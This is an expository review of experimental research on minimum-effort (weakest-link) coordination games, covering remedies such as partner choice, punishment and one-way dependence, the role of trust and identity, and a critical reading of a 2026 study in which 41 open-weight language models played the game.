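Under all these remedies, each player's payoff still depends on the whole group. Riedl and colleagues instead let players at Maastricht University choose whom to work with. In each of thirty rounds, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and marked the group members they wanted to interact with. Two players became partners for the round only if each had marked the other. A player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among themselves and their partners.

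Each player earned the payoff from the 1990 table, in points instead of cents, multiplied by the share of the other members who were that player's partners. A player partnered with everyone therefore played the ordinary game, and one with no partners earned nothing. Players could look up everyone's past efforts, including those of people they had not worked with.

Suppose seven players in a group of eight choose effort 7 and the eighth chooses effort 1. If everyone is connected, the seven earn 10 points each and the eighth earns 70. If the seven drop the eighth player and nobody changes effort, each of them has six of the seven possible partners and earns 111 points, while the eighth earns nothing. The lowest effort is therefore no longer safe, because it earns points only if others agree to work with the person who chooses it.

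| Group | Number of groups | Average effort | Average group minimum | Group earnings per round, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 players, no choice of partner | 8 | 4.00 | 2.93 | 630 |
| 8 players, choice of partner | 10 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 913 |
| 24 players, no choice of partner | 3 | 1.78 | 1.00 | 1,493 |
| 24 players, choice of partner | 3 | 6.83 | 5.41 | 2,444 |

Riedl and colleagues report that partner choice raised earnings by 40 to 60 percent. In nine of the ten groups of eight with partner choice, the minimum effort reached 7 within ten rounds. In two of the three groups of 24, everyone chose 7 from the tenth round until near the end, when a few players lowered their effort. Without partner choice, the minimum in the groups of 24 was 1 in every round.

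Exclusion seems to have produced this result. In the groups of eight, players dropped partners whose effort at least matched their own less than 1 percent of the time. But when a partner's effort was both lower than their own and the lowest among their partners, they dropped that partner 38 percent of the time. Low-effort players responded to being dropped by raising their effort in 72 to 81 percent of cases. They usually kept asking to work with the people who had dropped them, and those people later took them back.

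Exclusion was therefore mostly temporary. In the groups of 24, the share of possible partnerships that formed fell from 88 percent in the first round to 59 percent in the third, but stayed at or above 97 percent from the eleventh round on. One player, however, kept returning to lower efforts, and some members eventually excluded this player for good. On average, only 5 of the other 23 members asked to work with this player.

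Just over half of the exclusions in the groups of eight initially cost the excluder money. For example, if two partners choose 1, excluding only one of them leaves the minimum at 1 and lowers the excluder's payoff. Like leaders, these players gave up immediate earnings for a better chance of high effort later. Unlike a leader, who can only hope that others will follow, they also penalized players who didn't.

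Theory predicted the opposite result. Riedl and colleagues used an evolutionary model of best replies with occasional mistakes, which predicted that everyone would work with everyone else at the lowest effort, with or without partner choice.

Some features of the experiment probably made exclusion unusually powerful. Players saw everyone's effort, could drop one person without losing the others, and earned more with each additional partner. Riedl and colleagues note that people outside the laboratory often can't be so selective. For example, someone who moves away from a bad neighbour also leaves the good ones.

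### Punishment

Players who can't exclude a group member may still be able to punish one. Fabrice Le Lec, Astrid Matthey and Ondřej Rydval studied voluntary sanctions in *Punishing the weakest link* (2023). An earlier version, *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (2012), found that punishment increased efficiency.

Fines work on cautious players in weakest-link games by making low effort more expensive. The need for punishment isn't obvious, because players can't profit from free-riding in these games.

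Suppose players impose a sixty-cent fine on anyone who chooses 1 when all the others choose 7. In the 1990 game, a player then gains $1.20 instead of sixty cents by choosing 7 rather than 1 if the others all choose 7, and still loses sixty cents if one of them chooses 1. To justify choosing 7, the chance that all the others will do so now has to be one third instead of one half. In a group of four, the confidence needed in each of the other players drops from 79 to 69 percent, but in a group of fifteen it drops only from 95 to 92 percent. On this calculation, a fine would need to be very large to move a big group to high effort in a single round. It could do more over many rounds if it taught low-effort players to expect high effort from the rest.

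### Depending on only some of the others

An organisation can also change who depends on whom. Much real work flows in one direction. On a production line, for example, workers suffer from mistakes made before their step but not from those made after it.

Experimenters in Sydney tested the difference between one-way and looped dependence in 2017 with 421 people, who played ten rounds in groups of up to twelve. Players chose efforts from 1 to 7, and the cost ratio was two thirds. Each player's reward depended on the lowest effort among that player and certain other group members. In some groups, the dependence ran only one way, from the first player to the last. In others, a single added link made the first player depend on the last, closing a loop.

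| Six players | Average final effort, no loop | Average final effort, with the added link |
|---|---|---|
| Each depends on the player just before | 6.52 | 4.90 |
| Each depends on all the players before | 6.72 | 2.08 |

Without a loop, the first player depends on nobody and does best to choose 7 regardless. The second player can be fairly confident of this and choose 7 too, then the third, and so on, so everyone choosing 7 is the only equilibrium. With a loop, every player depends on another, so nobody has the first player's certainty. One player's doubt can spread around the loop and back to that player, and any common effort is an equilibrium again.

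In the groups where players depended on everybody before them, that one extra link lowered average effort from near the top of the range to near the bottom. Group size alone evidently doesn't cause the collapse, since everyone in two groups of twelve without loops chose 7 in the final round. When the experimenters added a player who reliably chose 7 to groups with loops, the others did no better. Even without loops, some caution remained, and players further down the line tended to choose slightly lower efforts.

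Coordination also depends on whose effort a player can see. Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, let players watch others' choices as they made them. Almost all groups reached the efficient equilibrium when everyone could watch everyone. When players sat in a virtual circle and saw only their immediate neighbours, watching did not help. A player who sees both neighbours choose 7 still doesn't know what the rest are choosing, and any one of them can set the minimum.

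### Commitments that match the others

Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend a binding promise to match the lowest effort among the others. This is an example of what they call a reaction function, a rule that gives a player's effort for every combination of the others' efforts. Once everyone has submitted a rule, a smart contract looks for a set of efforts that satisfies every rule.

In a four-player game with the 1990 payoffs, suppose three players promise to match the lowest effort among the others, and the fourth commits to 3 regardless. The contract can start everyone at 7 and then apply these rules. The fourth player drops to 3, the other three drop to 3 to match, and nothing changes after that. All four earn $0.90. In the ordinary game, if three players had chosen 7 and the fourth had chosen 3, those three would each have earned $0.50.

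The fourth player can do better by promising to match too. If everyone starts at 7, no rule then requires a change, and everyone earns $1.30.

But four promises to match are also satisfied if everyone chooses 1. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of promises by the best outcome consistent with it. A working contract would have to build in that choice, for example by starting at the highest effort level and moving down, because a contract that started at 1 would stay there.

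Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove a stronger result for high effort costs. With seven effort levels and a cost ratio above five sixths, promising to match the lowest effort is at least as good as any other promise, provided that the others' rules never lower their effort in response to higher effort. The 1990 game, with a cost ratio of one half, falls outside this range. The proposal is purely theoretical so far. It is meant for investments, where each player leaves a deposit and the contract spends the agreed part of it. Such a contract can't control physical effort, such as how fast a baggage handler works.

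### What each remedy asks of an organisation

The remedies differ a good deal in what an employer would have to provide.

| Remedy | What the organisation needs | Group sizes mentioned above |
|---|---|---|
| Free announcements | A chance for everyone to state a plan and see the others' plans before work starts | 2 and 9 |
| Public recommendation | A message that all members hear together, and stable membership | 5 |
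| Leading by example | Work that others can see, and someone willing to risk a loss | 4 and 10 |
| Choice of partners | A record of each person's effort, and freedom to refuse colleagues | 8 and 24 |
| One-way dependence | Tasks and pay that form no loops | 3 to 12 |
| Matching commitments | Contributions that a contract can measure and carry out | Theory only |

Riedl and colleagues argue that partner choice is probably cheaper than a bonus and more effective than slow growth. It has the best results in large groups that start from scratch, though the evidence is only three groups of 24. But it was cheap partly because the laboratory computers already recorded everyone's effort. A firm would have to measure each person's work, let staff turn colleagues away, and accept some lost output in the meantime. Partner choice also can't be used where jobs depend on each other, as at an airport, where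 the fuelling crew can't refuse to work with the baggage handlers.

One-way dependence doesn't need that freedom, but people at the start of the line can't share in the success or failure of those at the end. An airline that pays its whole ground crew a bonus for punctual departures creates the same loops of dependence that did badly in Sydney. If it can tell which team caused a delay, it could instead pay each team for its own part of the job.

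If the team is fixed and everyone's pay depends on the joint result, a public recommendation is the easiest thing to try. It costs almost nothing, and it worked in every fixed group of five that heard it. It is likely to work less well for an employer who relies on temporary staff, since the reshuffled groups in Auckland also needed a bonus.

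## Trust, beliefs and personal traits

Many of the remedies that work without extra pay give players more reason to expect high effort from one another, so distrust is an obvious possible explanation when a group settles on low effort. But "trust" can mean three different things here, and the evidence differs for each.

So far, trust has meant the belief that no other member will choose a lower effort. Trust in announcements is the belief that people will do what they said they would. General trust is a disposition to think well of strangers, and surveys measure it by asking whether most people can be trusted. A player can have one kind without the others. For example, a player who believes a colleague's announcement of low effort has trust in announcements but lacks the first kind of trust. Even someone who thinks well of nearly everybody may still expect one person in a group of fifteen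 to choose low effort.

Doubts about one another's promises can't explain why effort fell in the 1990 experiment, because the players could not talk. A lack of general trust can't be the whole reason either, because students whose effort had collapsed in a large group later reached an effort of 7 in fixed pairs in the same session, and they had presumably not become more trusting in between.

### What players expect of one another

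The most detailed record of players' expectations comes from Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022), in *Leading to Efficient Coordination*. They had 248 students in Innsbruck play thirty rounds in fixed groups of four, choosing efforts from 110 to 170. Each unit of the group minimum earned one point, and each unit of effort cost either half a point or a tenth of a point. The cost changed after rounds 10 and 20. In every round, players also predicted the lowest effort among the other three. The experimenters paid for accurate predictions in some rounds and for the game in the rest, and told players only at the end which rounds were which.

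The average prediction was never off by more than about three points on a 60-point scale. By the main estimate, a player who expected the others' minimum to be one point higher chose about three quarters of a point more effort.

Beliefs and efforts influence each other over the thirty rounds, so a correlation between them would not show which drives which. Feri and colleagues therefore used only the part of each belief that they could predict from events at least two rounds earlier. This isolates the effect of beliefs if those earlier rounds influence present effort only through present beliefs and the player's last choice. That assumption would fail if a player were following a longer plan. Another version of the calculation gives an effect of a little over 0.4 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

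Players' expectations differ even before anyone has played. Feri and colleagues recount that some players in the 1990 experiment began optimistic and others pessimistic, although they all had the same payoff table. They can't all have based their expectations on the payoffs alone.

In *Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers* (2024), a study of 718 people aged 9 to 18, those who expected others to choose the efficient option were more likely to choose it themselves. The link remained after the researchers controlled for patience and for attitudes to risk and to other people's payoffs.

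### Choosing more than one expects

If players cared only about the current round and were sure of their predictions, they would choose exactly the minimum they expected from the others. Many of the Innsbruck students repeatedly chose more. Over the first five rounds, effort exceeded expectation by an average of 6 to 10 points, depending on the cost of effort and on what players could see. The average gap stayed above zero in all thirty rounds, but was below one point over the last five.

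Feri and colleagues interpret the gap as leadership, where players pay for extra effort now to get the others to raise theirs later. Uncertainty may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. When effort costs only a tenth of the reward, a player who is unsure of the others' minimum should choose well above their own average guess, because aiming too low costs more than aiming too high. At a cost of one half, uncertainty gives players little reason to do this. But groups that started at that cost still had an average gap of 6 to 8 points in the first five rounds, so leadership probably explains much of the gap.

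Leading worked better when other players could see it. Among groups that started at the low cost, the average minimum rose by about 12 points within the first ten rounds when players saw everyone's efforts, but by less than 4 when they saw only the minimum.

### Who leads

In a questionnaire after the game, 38 percent of the Innsbruck students said they trusted people they did not know. These students chose 6.8 points more than they expected from others, compared with 4.3 points for less trusting members of the same groups. The difference was also larger for students who did well on the cognitive reflection test, a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, at 6.0 points compared with 3.9.

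Feri and colleagues say that this leadership did not come from more optimistic beliefs, but by their estimates, trusting players also expected minimums about three points higher. General trust therefore seems to go with higher expectations and a greater willingness to exceed them. It had no detectable effect on players' first efforts or earnings. The earnings result is unsurprising, since a leader pays for the extra effort but shares the gain from any rise in the minimum with everyone else.

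Students answered the questionnaire after thirty rounds of play, so a good experience may have made some of them report more trust. Comparing members of the same group reduces this problem, because they had all experienced the same minimums.

Players in the 2013 Copenhagen experiment also answered questions about trust after the game. More trusting players had chosen higher first efforts and were more likely to choose above the minimum later. But a group's average trust did not predict its final minimum, perhaps because one distrustful member can set the minimum for three trusting ones. The only trait that did predict it was the group's average score on a cognitive reflection test.

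In *Social capital and equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Bosworth (2011) asked 80 students in Pittsburgh about trust before they played ten rounds of a two-player stag hunt, with a new partner each round. Hunting the stag paid $7 if the partner did the same and nothing otherwise, while the safe choice always paid $5. Hunting the stag therefore had the higher expected payoff only if a player was more than 71 percent sure that the partner would do the same.

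Students who said that most people can be trusted chose the stag more often over the ten rounds, but choices in all four sessions shifted toward the safe option. Students in a session affected one another's choices, so the very small p-values overstate the strength of the evidence from four sessions.

The students also guessed how many others in the room had chosen the stag in the first round. Their guesses were strongly correlated with their own choices (rank correlation 0.67), but they guessed after choosing, and some may have assumed that others thought as they did. Answers to the standard trust question had no detectable link with the guesses, and answers to a question about whether most people try to be fair had only a weak one.

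Thöni, Tyran and Wengström found a similar split in a public goods game, where answers to the trust question reflected people's own willingness to cooperate, while answers to the fairness question reflected what they expected of others. Low general trust in a survey is therefore not direct evidence that people expect low effort from others.

Bosworth also tested whether trusting people give less weight to disappointing partners, and found that they did not. The only clear difference was that students who thought people were fair gave such partners more weight.

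Researchers often measure trust with another game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Bosworth notes that a 2000 experiment by Edward Glaeser and three colleagues found no link between survey answers about trust and the amount people sent. But the sender in that game relies on the receiver to give up money, while a stag hunter relies on the partner only to act in their own interest, so a person could reasonably trust strangers in the stag hunt but not in the sending game.

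### High effort in Denmark

Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, found that groups in Copenhagen often reached the efficient equilibrium, even with six members. Groups in other countries had done much worse in experiments with the same design. In Copenhagen, groups with a larger share of Danes also had higher minimum effort. According to Feri and colleagues, Engelmann and Normann attribute this to the homogeneity of the Danish population and high trust in Danish institutions and society.

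Danes do report unusually high general trust. In the 2008 figures from the World Values Survey, 76 percent of them said that most people can be trusted, compared with 39 percent of Germans. Suppose that everyone who gives this answer chooses 7 and everyone else chooses less. The chance that a group contains only trusting people would then be:

| Share of people who trust strangers | Group of 4 | Group of 6 | Group of 15 |
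|---|---|---|---|
| 76 percent | 33% | 19% | 1.6% |
| 39 percent | 2.3% | 0.4% | Almost zero |

On these assumptions, a difference in national trust could matter a great deal in a group of six, but even Denmark's level of trust would almost never keep a group of fifteen from settling on low effort.

A large group's minimum effort can fall even if every member fully trusts the others. If each of fifteen players chooses a low effort by mistake once in a hundred rounds, about 78 percent of groups will have at least one mistake in ten rounds. The group can recover if everyone treats the low minimum as an accident. The chance that any of a player's fourteen partners will make a mistake in the next round is only about 13 percent, so an effort of 7 is still the better choice. But players who see only the minimum can't tell whether it came from a mistake or from caution.

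The 2013 Copenhagen experiment did not repeat the earlier success. Danes again started with higher efforts, and they scored higher on trust, altruism and patience, but groups with more Danes did not coordinate better. The higher cost ratio in 2013 doesn't easily explain this, because the groups were also smaller. At that ratio, a player in a group of four needs to be 87 percent confident in each of the others, about the same as a player in the earlier groups of six.

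German students in Karlsruhe produced some of the best results for groups of eight, although Germans report much less trust than Danes do. National trust may help a group start at high effort, but it does not reliably predict the level the group settles on. Danes in mixed groups may also have been unsure what foreign students would do. If so, the share of Danes mattered because of familiarity rather than trust in strangers.

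### A shared identity

Experimenters can't assign nationality at random, but they can create a group identity in the laboratory. Chen and Chen, in *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, did this with 216 people at the University of Michigan. Players drew red or green cards to form two groups. In some sessions, they played the minimum-effort game immediately afterward. In others, the members of each group first used an online chat to work out whether Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky had painted each of two pictures.

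Everyone then played fifty rounds in changing pairs, with efforts from 110 to 170 and a cost ratio of three quarters. Some players met only members of their own group, and others only members of the other group. The table compares their average efforts with those of players who had no groups.

| Partners | Card colour only | Card colour and joint problem |
|---|---|---|
| Own group | 9 higher, not significant | 24 higher |
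| Other group | 11 higher, not significant | No difference |

Working on a problem together had a large effect on effort, while a label alone had no clear effect. In all three sessions where players met partners from their own problem-solving group, effort rose toward the top of the range. These players had fewer possible partners than players in the sessions without groups, which might have helped. But players who met only the other group had nearly as few, and their effort did not rise in the same way after the joint problem.

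Chen and Chen explain the result by concern for others' payoffs, not by trust. In their model, a player gives weight α to the average payoff of the others and weight 1 − α to their own. The player then acts as if the cost of effort were multiplied by 1 − α. By the potential function, high effort wins when

cost ratio × (1 − α) × n < 1

α has to be above one third for a pair with a cost ratio of three quarters, and above 87 percent for a group of fifteen with a cost ratio of one half. The second threshold is high for people who have solved just one puzzle together.

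The experiment doesn't rule out trust as an explanation. Solving a problem together may also lead people to expect more of one another, and Chen and Chen did not measure those expectations. Economists at the University of Nottingham later found that groups whose members felt close to one another did much better in weakest-link games. Their exploratory analysis suggested that beliefs, more than concern for others, were the main reason.

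Reminding people of some identities seems to make coordination harder. *Knowledge acquisition or incentive to foster coordination* (Lefebvre and Martin-Bonnel de Longchamp, 2022) describes a 2014 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reminding students of their school raised coordination, while reminding them of their ethnic identity made high effort less likely.

### Risk and loss

A player who expects high effort from the others might still choose low effort to avoid risk. Risk aversion is therefore another possible explanation for low effort, but the evidence is mixed. In Innsbruck, students chose between a sure sum and a 75 percent chance of twice as much. Those who took the sure sum did not choose clearly lower efforts or expect less effort from others, but they earned less in the game, so a measure with only two categories may have missed some effect. Bosworth found no link between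 attitudes to financial risk and first choices. In the 2013 Copenhagen experiment, however, risk-averse players chose lower first efforts and were less likely to choose above the minimum later.

Risk aversion may lower some players' efforts, but it doesn't explain why effort falls from round to round, since people's attitudes to risk probably change little in ten rounds. Their expectations can change after a single round.

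Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Suppose a player in the 1990 game treats the safe seventy cents as the starting point and counts each cent below it double. With one partner, the confidence this player needs in the partner to choose high effort rises from 50 to 67 percent. With fourteen others, the confidence needed in each rises only from 95 to 97 percent. Loss aversion could therefore matter in pairs, but a large group is nearly as hard to coordinate without it.

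There is little direct evidence on loss aversion. Feri and colleagues also asked students to choose between a sure loss and a gamble on a larger one, and the answers predicted first efforts and beliefs less well than the question about gains. But that question involved only losses, so it didn't measure loss aversion, which is about how people weigh gains against losses. A wish to avoid losses can also raise effort, and may have helped the players who bid for their places in the 1993 median game reach 7.

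### Does trust come first?

Players' trust in each other's efforts depends partly on what the group has already done. In the Innsbruck experiment, when the previous minimum was one point lower, players' next predictions were 0.8 to 0.9 points lower. An unlucky first round can therefore create distrust among players who had no particular reason for it. Ye and colleagues rely on the same process when they recommend raising stakes gradually.

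Half of the Innsbruck groups played first with the high effort cost, then with the low one, then with the high one again. Their average minimum effort late in each ten-round block shows how much a group's history can matter.

| Cost of a unit of effort | Groups that saw all efforts | Groups that saw only the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, first block | 139.8 | 132.9 |
| 0.1, second block | 153.1 | 156.3 |
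| 0.5, third block | 151.2 | 153.9 |

The same people faced the same cost in the first and third blocks, but their minimums were 11 to 21 points higher in the third. Practice may explain some of the rise, but success at the low cost probably also gave players a reason to trust one another.

In *One-shot exogenous interventions increase subsequent coordination in Denmark, Spain and Ghana*, researchers told some players which effort to choose for one round. These players later coordinated better than players who had received no instruction. The researchers attribute this to a change in what players expected of one another.

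To test whether trust also causes effort, experimenters have to change what players believe without changing the game or its history. Jansson and Eriksson (2015), in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, did this in a stag hunt by telling players whether their partner's general trust was "high" or "low". The labels came from actual measurements in one version and were arbitrary in another. What players were told about their partner strongly predicted their choices, and so did what they were told their partner had heard about them.

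An arbitrary label carries no information about the partner's real character, so its effect has to come from the player's beliefs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of cause than a correlation between survey answers and effort, and it supports the idea that people hold back partly because they think others doubt them. However, it tested beliefs about a single partner, and in a large group a player would have to believe something similar about everyone.

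## Forty-one open-weight language models in a ten-player game, 2026

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 open-weight language models play the minimum-effort game in groups of ten. Most of the models averaged high effort, whereas people in groups that large usually end near the lowest effort level. But the researchers reported only average effort, which can be high even when the group minimum is zero.

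Developers now often split a job among several copies of a language model, but testing such a team on real work is expensive. Kumar and colleagues wanted a less expensive way to pick models for teamwork. They gave each model six games about cooperation, including the weakest-link game, and checked whether the results predicted how well teams of the same model wrote scientific reports. The games took a median of 38 times fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than the report writing.

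### Ten copies of one model

All 41 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They came from twelve families, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, so the results may not apply to them.

Ten copies of the same model played together, in two groups of five. Each copy chose a whole-number effort from 0 to 10 and earned

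payoff = 2 × (lowest effort among all ten players) − own effort

Everyone earns 10 if all ten players choose 10, and nothing if all ten choose 0. A player who chooses 10 while someone else chooses 0 loses 10. The game lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran it 50 times for each model, giving 2,500 choices per model in the standard version.

The division into two groups doesn't affect the payoffs, because the minimum is taken across both groups. It only gives each player a label, and a label alone had no clear effect on people's effort in Chen and Chen's experiment. The language-model researchers also wrote a prompt for group discussion, but they do not list discussion among the conditions they tested.

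The cost ratio is one half, as in 1990. In a single round, choosing 10 therefore beats the safe choice of 0 only if a player is at least 93 percent sure that each of the nine others will choose 10. The potential function also favours zero effort, since nb/a is 5.

But both figures assume independent choices, and copies of one model are likely to choose alike because their instructions differ only in the player's name and group. A player who knew this would need only a little more than even odds. The instructions don't reveal who the other players are, so a model would have to guess. If a model answers 10 to every question of this kind, though, its ten copies will coordinate perfectly without thinking about the other players at all.

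### The same answer in different games

Some of the smallest models may have succeeded this way. The table compares their averages with those of three larger models in the weakest-link game and two of the other games.

| Models | Weakest-link effort | Amount taken from a shared pool | Contribution per round to avert a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 1B | 9.9 to 10.0 | 9.5 to 10.0 | 8.7 to 9.8 |
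| OLMo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 | 6.1 to 9.5 | 4.1 to 5.3 | 1.0 to 2.1 |

In the shared-pool game, ten players can each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. Whatever they leave triples, and they share it equally. Each player ends with 30 tokens if nobody takes anything and with 10 if everyone takes the maximum, but an individual player always gains by taking more.

In the disaster game, ten players must together contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50 percent chance of losing all their savings. One token each per round is enough. The researchers put the fair share at 1.25, which would be right for eight players. If each member contributes 9 tokens per round, the group raises 900, and each member gives up 80 tokens more than necessary.

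The three small models chose close to 10 every time. That is the best choice for the group in the weakest-link game, the selfish choice in the shared-pool game and a wasteful one in the disaster game. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models fail to tell the games apart and fall back on extreme choices. The models' near-perfect effort in the weakest-link game is therefore poor evidence that they understood it or expected high effort from the others.

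The larger models adapted better to each game but chose lower effort in the minimum-effort game. A cautious player who understood the risk might do the same, so lower average effort does not necessarily mean worse reasoning.

The researchers' main result is that 64 percent of models came within a fifth of the best outcome, meaning an average effort of 8 or more. This can't be a share of models, because 26 of 41 would be 63 percent and 27 would be 66 percent, and the matching figure for the shared-pool game, 0.5 percent, would be less than one model. The figures are more likely to be shares of all the runs.

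### Why average effort is a poor measure

In this game, the average earnings of the ten players are

average earnings = 2 × (group minimum) − (average effort)

Average effort enters the earnings formula with a minus sign, so at any given minimum, a group with higher average effort earns less because effort above the minimum is wasted. Four possible rounds show how misleading the measure can be.

| Choices of the ten players | Average effort | Group minimum | Average earnings |
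|---|---|---|---|
| All choose 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Five choose 10, five choose 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Nine choose 10, one chooses 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| All choose 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third group did much worse than the last group, which wasted no effort. Average effort does not reflect this, because it was equal in the first three groups and lowest in the last.

A very high average effort limits how low the minimum can be, because the lowest player's shortfall from 10 can't exceed the combined shortfall of all ten players. At an average effort of 9.9, the combined shortfall averages 1 per round, so the minimum must have averaged at least 9. At 9.5, it must have averaged at least 5. At 9 or below, it could have been 0 in every round.

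The small models that averaged 9.9 or more must therefore have kept their minimums high, whatever the cause. Results for a model that averaged 6.1 could range from ten copies agreeing on about 6 and earning about 6 each to groups with a minimum of zero losing about 6 each. Even in a run that counts toward the 64 percent, the copies could have lost money in every round.

Copies of one model probably agree more often than strangers do, so the worst cases may be rare. The researchers say they are releasing their data, which others could use to calculate the minimum and the earnings in every round.

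### Hints in the instructions

The standard instructions name the game, give the payoff formula and warn that high-effort players lose out if anyone chooses low effort. They also include the sentence "The best outcome for everyone is if all players choose 10" and caution that this requires trusting the others not to choose lower.

This is close to the recommendation that worked so well in Auckland when fixed groups heard it read aloud. The models' version is weaker in one respect, because it lacks the statement that all the other players have read it too. But it still recommends one of the eleven equilibria, and choosing one is a large part of the problem players are supposed to solve.

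Kumar and colleagues also tried alternate instructions that omit that sentence. They found no effect from the wording, with an estimated difference of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the estimate pools the weakest-link game with the others. If the hint mattered only in the weakest-link game, its effect there could be no more than small. The pooled estimate could hide a larger effect if the new wording pushed choices the opposite way in another game.

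The researchers' description of the two versions as differing only on the surface is not quite accurate for this game. The alternate version drops the hint but keeps a milder one by describing the challenge as coordinating on a high effort level. It also tells each player that there are seven other participants in two groups of five, when there are nine others. A cleaner test would delete only the sentence containing the original hint and report the weakest-link game separately.

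Another line in the published general prompt for each round could matter more. It requires each player's total allocation to equal exactly their endowment of 10 tokens. This makes sense in a public goods game, where players divide their tokens among several uses, but in the weakest-link game, a player who took it literally would have to choose 10.

The researchers do not say whether the line appeared in the weakest-link game. If it did, many models must have ignored it, because several larger ones averaged well below 10. But it would explain why some small models chose close to 10 in both this game and the shared-pool game.

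### Prompting, model size and group size

To compare games, Kumar and colleagues scored each run on a scale where 0 is the best outcome for the group and 1 is the Nash equilibrium. For the weakest-link game, they gave an effort of 10 a score of 0 and an effort of 0 a score of 1.

This works for the shared-pool game, where the only equilibrium is for everyone to take the maximum. In the weakest-link game, everyone choosing 10 is also a Nash equilibrium, as the researchers note. They interpret choices near the Nash end of the scale as individualism, but a low choice in this game may instead reflect doubt that the others will choose high numbers.

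The weakest-link game was the easiest of the six for the models. Their results were closer to the best outcome than in the disaster game, by about half the length of the scale. The researchers infer that language models find coordination much easier than managing a shared resource, which is plausible because the weakest-link game leaves no room for free-riding. But the comparison is partly between a game whose best outcome is an equilibrium and games whose best outcome isn't, so we can learn little from it about how much the models trust one another.

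Asking models to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) made no difference. Asking them to consider what the other players are thinking (theory-of-mind prompting) moved choices 0.035 closer to the best outcome, which would be about a third of a unit of effort in the weakest-link game.

However, this estimate is also an average over all six games. Thinking about the other players could easily have a different effect in the minimum-effort game, because a player who considers the others' doubts has a reason to choose lower effort.

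Larger models also did better across the six games combined. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a result 0.058 closer to the best outcome, or a little over half a unit on the effort scale. The weakest-link game may again be an exception, because three of the smaller models had nearly perfect averages and three of the larger ones did not.

Group size had no clear effect. The researchers varied the size of each group from 3 to 10 in the weakest-link game, so between 6 and 20 players shared a minimum. The result is weak evidence of a difference from people, because the test could hardly have found the human pattern. It pools the games, and in the weakest-link game it never has only two or three players sharing a minimum. In Weber's results from people, most of the decline in effort happens before a group reaches six.

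Average effort is also the wrong measure for this purpose. If each copy independently chooses 10 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, average effort stays the same as the group grows, but results get steadily worse.

| Players in total | Confidence needed in each other player | Average effort | Chance that all choose 10 | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.87 | 9.5 | 0.74 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 9.5 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
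| 16 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.44 | −0.7 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 9.5 | 0.36 | −2.3 |

The smaller groups make money here and the larger ones lose it, but measuring only average effort would show no effect of group size.

### The comparison with people

Kumar and colleagues write that people consistently converge to a mean effort of about 3 to 4 within five to ten rounds, citing the 1990 experiment and Devetag and Ortmann's survey. Large groups in the 1990 experiment had lower results. By the tenth round, 72 percent of players were choosing 1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Even if all the others had chosen 7, the mean would have been 2.7, or 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

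The gap in average effort between the models and those students is therefore probably wider than the researchers suggest. But their averages cover all five rounds, including the first, before effort has had a chance to fall. A fairer comparison would use the minimum effort in the fifth round, which was at the bottom of the scale for all the groups of eight or more in Weber's collection.

The conditions also differed in ways that favour the models. Each model played with copies of itself for points, after reading which outcome was best, whereas the students had different expectations and played for real money. A group of ten different models would be closer to a group of strangers, and a model that always chooses 10 would do badly in it if even one of the others chose a low number.

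### From the game to scientific reports

In the second half of the study, four teams of models analysed a dataset in sequence. The first prepared the data, the second built a statistical model, the third evaluated it and the fourth wrote the report. Each team had two or three copies of the same language model in different roles, and all four teams shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10.

The researchers generated the data, so they knew what a correct report should contain, such as the number of species in an ecological dataset. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored each report for accuracy, quality and completeness. The researchers then estimated how the scores varied with weakest-link effort, controlling for results in the other games and several measures of general ability.

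The table gives the change in each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model whose weakest-link effort was one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures the typical spread among the models. The latest version of Kumar and colleagues' analysis covers more models than an earlier one and adds a mathematics test to the measures of ability.

| Score | Earlier analysis, 34 models | Latest analysis, 41 models |
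|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.048 | +0.019 |
| Quality | +0.091 | −0.039 |
| Completeness | +0.150 | −0.096 |

In the latest figures, models that chose more effort in the game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but the reports were lower in quality and less complete. Completeness, the share of seven required sections that have real content, was lower by about two thirds of a section, but this difference did not hold up in a second analysis. The researchers still write in their abstract that models that coordinate well produce better reports on all three outcomes, but for the weakest-link game this is now true only of accuracy.

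Accuracy is also the hardest of the three to score. When a second language model, from Google, rated many of the same reports, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.59 for accuracy and 0.88 for quality. Two human experts who rated a sample of 50 reports also agreed less about accuracy than about the other scores. A change of 0.019 is small relative to this disagreement, though random errors by the judge should average out over many reports.

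Estimates that change sign when seven models are added to the sample are fragile, and the study's design helps explain why. Each model has the same weakest-link score in every report it writes, so thousands of reports provide only 41 scores to compare. The researchers' formula has no term for other lasting differences between models, so it treats repeated reports from one model as independent evidence and makes the results look more certain than they are.

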